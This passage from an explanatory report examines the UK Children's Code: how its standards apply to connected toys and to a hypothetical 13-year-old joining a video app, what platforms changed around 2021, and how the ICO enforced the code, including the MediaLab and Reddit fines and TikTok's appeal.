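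The fourteenth standard applies the code to connected toys and devices, such as a teddy bear that records a child's speech and sends it to a server. Buyers should be able to read the privacy information before they pay, and the toy should show when it is recording, perhaps with a light. It may listen for its name but should not collect personal data while listening. A maker that buys the online service from another company is still responsible for its own duties. The code does not cover toys that store data only on the device.

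### A worked example: a 13-year-old joins a video app

In this hypothetical example, Maya, a 13-year-old in Leeds, wants to join a free video-sharing app. The app makes its money from advertising, has its head office in California and sets a minimum age of 13.

The app is in scope because it serves people in the UK and is popular with teenagers. Its maker should have completed an impact assessment before launch, under the second standard and Article 35.

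The third standard applies at sign-up. The app profiles users on a large scale, so its processing is probably high risk, and a typed birth date is not enough to keep out younger children or to treat Maya differently from an adult. If the app estimates her age from a selfie, the data minimisation and purpose limitation rules in Article 5 forbid it from keeping more data than it needs or using the result to send her birthday offers. The fourth standard and Articles 12 and 13 require it to explain its use of data in words or video suited to her age. At 13, she is old enough to consent for herself under Article 8.

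The seventh and twelfth standards and Article 25(2) require her account to be private and personalised advertising to be off by default. The app needs her consent to use cookies to target advertisements at her, and it may not get that consent by showing a bright "accept" button beside a faint "decline" button.

Under the tenth standard, location is also off by default. When Maya turns it on to show friends where she filmed a video, the app displays a symbol to show that location is on, and it hides her location from others again when the session ends. Under the eighth standard and Article 5(1)(c), the app should not collect her exact position if it only needs to know which country she is in.

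The company is most likely to resist over recommendations. It can argue that people come to the app for a personalised feed, so profiling is core to the service and needs no switch. The code does not settle this for video apps, but it counts profiling as core only when it is "completely intrinsic" to the service, and its example of a music download service treats recommendations as separate from search. The better reading seems to be that if Maya can search for videos or follow people she knows, the app is usable without profiling, so her personalised feed should be off by default. An app that offered only a personalised feed would have a stronger case, which gives companies an incentive to leave out other ways to find videos.

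Even if the company won that argument, the twelfth standard would still require it to have a lawful basis under Article 6 and measures to keep harmful videos out of Maya's feed. Without those measures, it could not profile her to recommend videos. The regulator has since taken a stricter position on profiling, telling organisations in May 2026 guidance to avoid profiling children "wherever possible", as Mondaq reports.

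Suppose Maya then stops opening the app for a few days. The ICO lists notifications timed to a user's absence among the engagement strategies that may be harmful, and both the fifth standard and the fairness rule in Article 5(1)(a) count against sending her one. A reminder sent to every user at six o'clock is harder to challenge because it doesn't use the company's data about her habits.

The fifteenth standard requires companies to give a child who decides to leave a service an easy way to ask for the deletion of their data. The child can make this request under Article 17 of the UK GDPR, and the company normally has a month to tell them what it has done, under Article 12(3).

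*Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports government plans to bar under-16s from holding accounts on most social media platforms from 26 May 2027. On an app covered by the ban, Maya could not hold an account until she was 16, and the code would then protect her for two years.

### What the code leaves out

The code regulates the use of personal data, not content as such. If Maya searches for a video about self-harm and finds one, the company's responsibility for it falls mainly under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. If the app recommends the same video because of what she watched last week, the code applies because the app used her data to show it to her, even though another user made the video. The ICO acknowledges that it is not an expert on children's health and relies on outside sources, such as film classifications and medical advice, to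 decide what is harmful.

The code applies only weakly to risks that involve neither harmful content nor a particular use of data. One example is a cruel message from a stranger, though the sixth standard applies if the company has promised to deal with bullying. Another is endless scrolling that works the same way for everyone, which was among the designs that worried Kidron's supporters.

The code's text also does not yet reflect the duty to consider children that Parliament added to Article 25 in 2025, although the ICO thinks a service that already follows the code is likely to meet the duty. Mondaq expects a revision later, and any new version will have to go before Parliament.

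## What platforms changed and what the regulator enforced

In the months before the code's transition year ended on 2 September 2021, TikTok, Google and Instagram announced several changes for teenage users that resembled measures in the code.

| Date | Service | Change | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | TikTok | Accounts private by default | Under 16 |
| March 2021 | Instagram | Adults cannot message teenagers who do not follow them | Under 18 |
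| July 2021 | Instagram | New accounts private by default | Under 16, or under 18 in some countries |
| July 2021 | Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Advertisers can target by age, gender and location only | Under 18, or older in some countries |
| August 2021 | YouTube | Autoplay off, and break and bedtime reminders on, by default | 13–17 |
| August 2021 | Google | Users cannot turn on location history; no advertising targeted by age, gender or interests | Under 18 |
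| August 2021 | TikTok | No push notifications after 9pm for 13- to 15-year-olds or 10pm for 16- and 17-year-olds | 13–17 |

All these changes applied beyond the UK, and none of the announcements credited the code. Some changes did not go as far as the code. TikTok, for example, made accounts private by default only for users under 16, while the code covers everyone under 18.

### Whether the code caused the changes

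Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, more than in any other year. Of the 128, 63 protected children by default. The companies announced 25 of these in 2021, compared with 12 in the previous four years combined.

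Steve Wood found the changes by searching company websites and press reports, and he counted each change separately, even when one announcement included several. A new default for millions of teenagers therefore counts the same as a new safety page, and a company that publicises its changes gets a higher count than one that makes them quietly. He also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, but only eight replied, with limited information.

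Only five of the announcements mentioned any law, and all five referred to EU legislation, so Wood had to infer the changes' connection to the code from their timing and content. Of the 25 default changes in 2021, 21 came in the summer or early autumn, around the code's deadline, and many did what its standards on default settings and profiling require.

Companies were under other pressures that year. Decision Marketing's *ICO insists kids are much safer online, but are they?* (2022) reports that the Irish data protection regulator had been investigating Instagram's handling of children's data since September 2020. The EU had proposed its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, in December 2020, and the UK Parliament was examining a draft Online Safety Bill. The ICO's 2023 evaluation also mentions the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, but she testified to the US Senate in October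 2021, too late to explain announcements made in July and August. The draft laws and the Irish inquiry may well have contributed to those announcements, though only the code had a deadline that September.

Companies were more open about the code when they spoke to legislators. As Wood records, TikTok's Theo Bertram told a Commons committee in September 2020 that the code was "already changing our business operations". A year later, Google told Parliament that it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with" the code. Both companies had an interest in pleasing politicians who liked the code, and neither named a particular change in these statements. But Google wrote its evidence within weeks of the YouTube changes, so the code very likely played some part in them.

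The same companies were less welcoming when other governments copied the code. California based a 2022 law on it. Federal judges blocked that law in 2023 and again in March 2025 at the request of NetChoice, a trade body whose members included Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Maryland's similar law took effect in October 2024.

The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from Poki, a much smaller company whose free games site has more than 60 million users worldwide. 5Rights approached Poki with evidence that it tracked children by default and shared their data with third parties. After eight months of discussions, Poki made high privacy the default, ended precise location tracking and stopped using profiles to choose advertisements. It made these changes only in the UK, so pressure from American or EU regulators is unlikely to explain them.

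Wood had overseen the code's development as the ICO's deputy commissioner, so he was not a detached observer. His report came from Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that 5Rights funds and jointly runs with the London School of Economics (LSE), and Kidron co-wrote the foreword. Readers can check his count, because he lists every change with a link to the announcement. His conclusion that regulation was driving important changes seems sound for the 2021 changes to default settings. It is less certain for all 128 changes, which include some made years before the code and others that he links mainly to EU law.

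### What companies and families told the ICO

For the ICO's evaluation, research companies surveyed online services three times between early 2021 and late 2022, and parents and children twice. The ICO's economists added a public consultation and interviews. They did not compare services covered by the code with similar services outside it, so the evaluation cannot show what would have happened without the code.

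In late 2022, 46% of the services surveyed believed they fully conformed with the code, and another 32% believed they largely conformed. These figures are self-assessments, and companies often misunderstood the code. When the researchers showed services seven statements about it, fewer than 1% picked out the two true ones. About half of the services thought they needed to make further changes.

The answers about costs are better evidence that the code had an effect. In late 2022, 29% of services that knew of the code had incurred costs related to it, and 85% of the services with such costs attributed them wholly or mostly to the code. But the share of services that had recently made changes fell from 37% in early 2021 to 27%. Some had already finished the easier work, while others saw little urgency because the ICO had not punished anyone.

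Awareness among families fell too. In 2021, 29% of parents and the same share of children had heard of the code. A year later, 20% of each group had. Lower awareness may not matter much for default settings, which protect children who have never heard of the code. False ages are a bigger problem, because a child who registers as an adult loses those defaults. In the survey, 39% of children had given a different age to get into a website, and half of parents had helped a child get round an age restriction.

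### From letters to investigations

A year after the code took full effect, the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said that the platforms' changes came "as a result of the ICO's action enforcing the code". Decision Marketing pointed out that the ICO had issued no fines or enforcement notices. The ICO was looking at more than 50 services and had four investigations open. Six months later, the ICO's own economists wrote that it was "impossible to know" how far the code explained the large platforms' changes.

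5Rights had been pressing the ICO to do more and submitting complaints about services it thought were breaking the code. In a November 2021 letter to the charity, the ICO indicated that adult-only sites were outside the code, a position it reversed in September 2022. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for letting children under 13 use its app, but that case concerned the period before the code came into force. TikTok appealed.

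The ICO adopted a more systematic approach in April 2024 with a strategy for social media and video-sharing platforms. It concentrated on default privacy and location settings, targeted advertising, recommender systems (the software that chooses what users see next) and children under 13. The ICO reviewed 32 platforms. By May 2025 it had raised concerns with 17 of them, according to its interim review, *Children’s code strategy* (2025). It had also issued four information notices, which are formal demands for information. Two platforms refused audits of their recommender systems and offered conversations instead.

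Eight platforms had made changes by then, and 11 had by December 2025, according to the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025). Twitch, Viber and Hoop improved their default privacy settings. X stopped showing advertisements to under-18s and removed their option to share a precise location. Dailymotion added a reminder, shown to children before they upload a video, not to disclose personal information.

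The ICO's reviewers interviewed three platforms about why they had acted. Dailymotion said that without the ICO it would have made different changes and taken longer. X said it would have changed its advertising anyway to fit its global policy, but could not say whether it would have changed its location settings. Three platforms are a small sample, and all of them were speaking to their regulator.

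Other services stopped admitting children. Flickr and BeFriend now accept only adults, and Frog left the UK. These cases are consistent with Lord Ashton's 2017 warning that some companies would rather exclude young users than redesign their services. Exclusion protects children from a service's data practices, but they also lose its benefits.

### Three counts of the children affected

The ICO has published three figures for the number of children its strategy has reached. The lowest estimates that at least 747,000 UK children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group, used the platforms that had made changes by May 2025. The ICO based it on an Ofcom survey and population statistics, and tried to count each child only once.

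The three million figure adds together the child users of each platform, so a child who uses three platforms is counted three times, and the number of individual children could be lower. The total in the interim review included one million users of platforms that were only planning changes. By December 2025, the ICO was reporting that changes platforms had already introduced affected more than three million users.

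The December update also gives a figure of "at least one million" children who had benefited, without explaining the calculation. This is probably an update of the 747,000 figure, since more platforms had made changes by then. All three figures count everyone on a platform that made a relevant change, however minor, and none measures whether children experienced less harm.

### The fines on MediaLab and Reddit

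In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. Later that month it fined Reddit £14.47 million. The ICO's *MediaLab penalty notice* (2026) and the summary in its *Reddit, Inc* (2026) list the same four articles of the UK GDPR: 5(1)(a) on lawful, fair and transparent processing, 6 on lawful basis, 8 on parental consent, and 35 on impact assessments.

Imgur's terms allowed children under 13 to use the site only with a parent's supervision. But from September 2021 to September 2025 its owner, MediaLab, had no age checks and no means of obtaining parental consent, according to the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026). Imgur blocked British users on 30 September 2025, less than three weeks after the ICO told MediaLab it intended to impose a fine. The ICO called the withdrawal a "commercial decision", but Lewis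 Silkin's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026) links it to the ICO's notice because of the timing.

Reddit banned children under 13 but did nothing to check ages until July 2025. It allowed teenagers to join but did not assess the risks to children until January 2025. In setting the fine, the ICO considered how many children were affected, the potential harm, how long the failures had lasted and Reddit's global turnover, according to its *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026).

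5Rights Foundation's *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children's Code* describes the MediaLab fine as "long-overdue". The title is fair politically but legally imprecise, because the ICO could have brought both cases under the UK GDPR without the code. The code did help define an adequate age check, and MediaLab's breach starts in the month the ICO began taking the code into account. But neither fine tests the code's more distinctive rules, such as those on private default settings and nudges.

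Reddit objects on privacy grounds. In London Loves Tech's *ICO fines Reddit more than 14 million*, a spokesperson calls it "counterintuitive" for the ICO to insist that Reddit collect "more private information on every UK user". Critics of the draft code raised the same concern in 2019, and it is a real drawback of age checks. But it does not explain why Reddit had no impact assessment, which it could have written without collecting anything from its users. The ICO reported on 1 April 2026 that Reddit had appealed to the First-tier Tribunal.

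### TikTok's recommendations

The ICO has made much less progress on recommender systems. By May 2025 it had not persuaded any platform to change how it recommends content to children. In February 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend content to them, and issued an information notice demanding documents.

TikTok appealed against the notice to the First-tier Tribunal. It argues that the notice concerns processing for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes, for which data protection law has special rules. TikTok does not have to hand over the material while the appeal is pending, and the tribunal had not ruled when the ICO published its December 2025 update. The appeal therefore delays the ICO's main attempt to apply the code's profiling standard to a major platform's feed.

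### From defaults to parental controls

Wood published a second study in May 2026, again through the centre run by 5Rights and LSE. He recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms answered his requests for information, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026), and several large platforms blamed a lack of resources.

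LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) reports that protective defaults were the largest category of change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat up to 2024, but that tools such as parental controls have since become the largest. Parents have to find these controls and turn them on, and few do. In his first study, Wood cited Snap's evidence to the US Senate that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or less than 1%, used its parental controls.

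Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, sees this as diluting the code's central idea. She also suggests, more generously, that the four companies had already built most of their defaults. Wood's figures fit both readings because they count only new changes. A company that made teenagers' accounts private in 2021 would not be counted for that in 2025, and the figures do not show that any company removed its earlier protections.

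On the other platforms, the most common changes were still to defaults, especially age assurance. Of the 70 platforms, 46 had some form of it, though 11 relied only on users stating their own age. Some AI chatbots had protective defaults, but unclear rules often left companies to set their own standards. Wood could not tell what had prompted the chatbot changes, but suggested that American lawsuits over child suicides may have played a part.

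### The code or the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 could not have required the changes platforms made in 2021, although companies could anticipate it. Ofcom's child protection codes under the Act took effect only in July 2025. The Act does not cover advertising to children, so limits on targeted advertising must have another cause, either the Children's Code or the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans profiling-based advertising to children.

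The Act explains the spread of age checks since mid-2025 better than the code does. Many platforms name the Act as their reason, according to Posos Devrani. Changes to recommender systems are harder to attribute to either one, because both apply to them. One platform told the ICO's reviewers that it struggled to work out where the two sets of expectations differed.

Reddit has had to deal with both laws at once. According to SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children’s privacy failures*, it introduced age checks in July 2025 to comply with the Online Safety Act. Users must now verify their age to see mature content, but they only have to state it to open an account. A 10-year-old who is kept from adult material can therefore still open an account by giving a false age, and Reddit can then collect her data. The ICO told Reddit that self-declaration was too easy to bypass.
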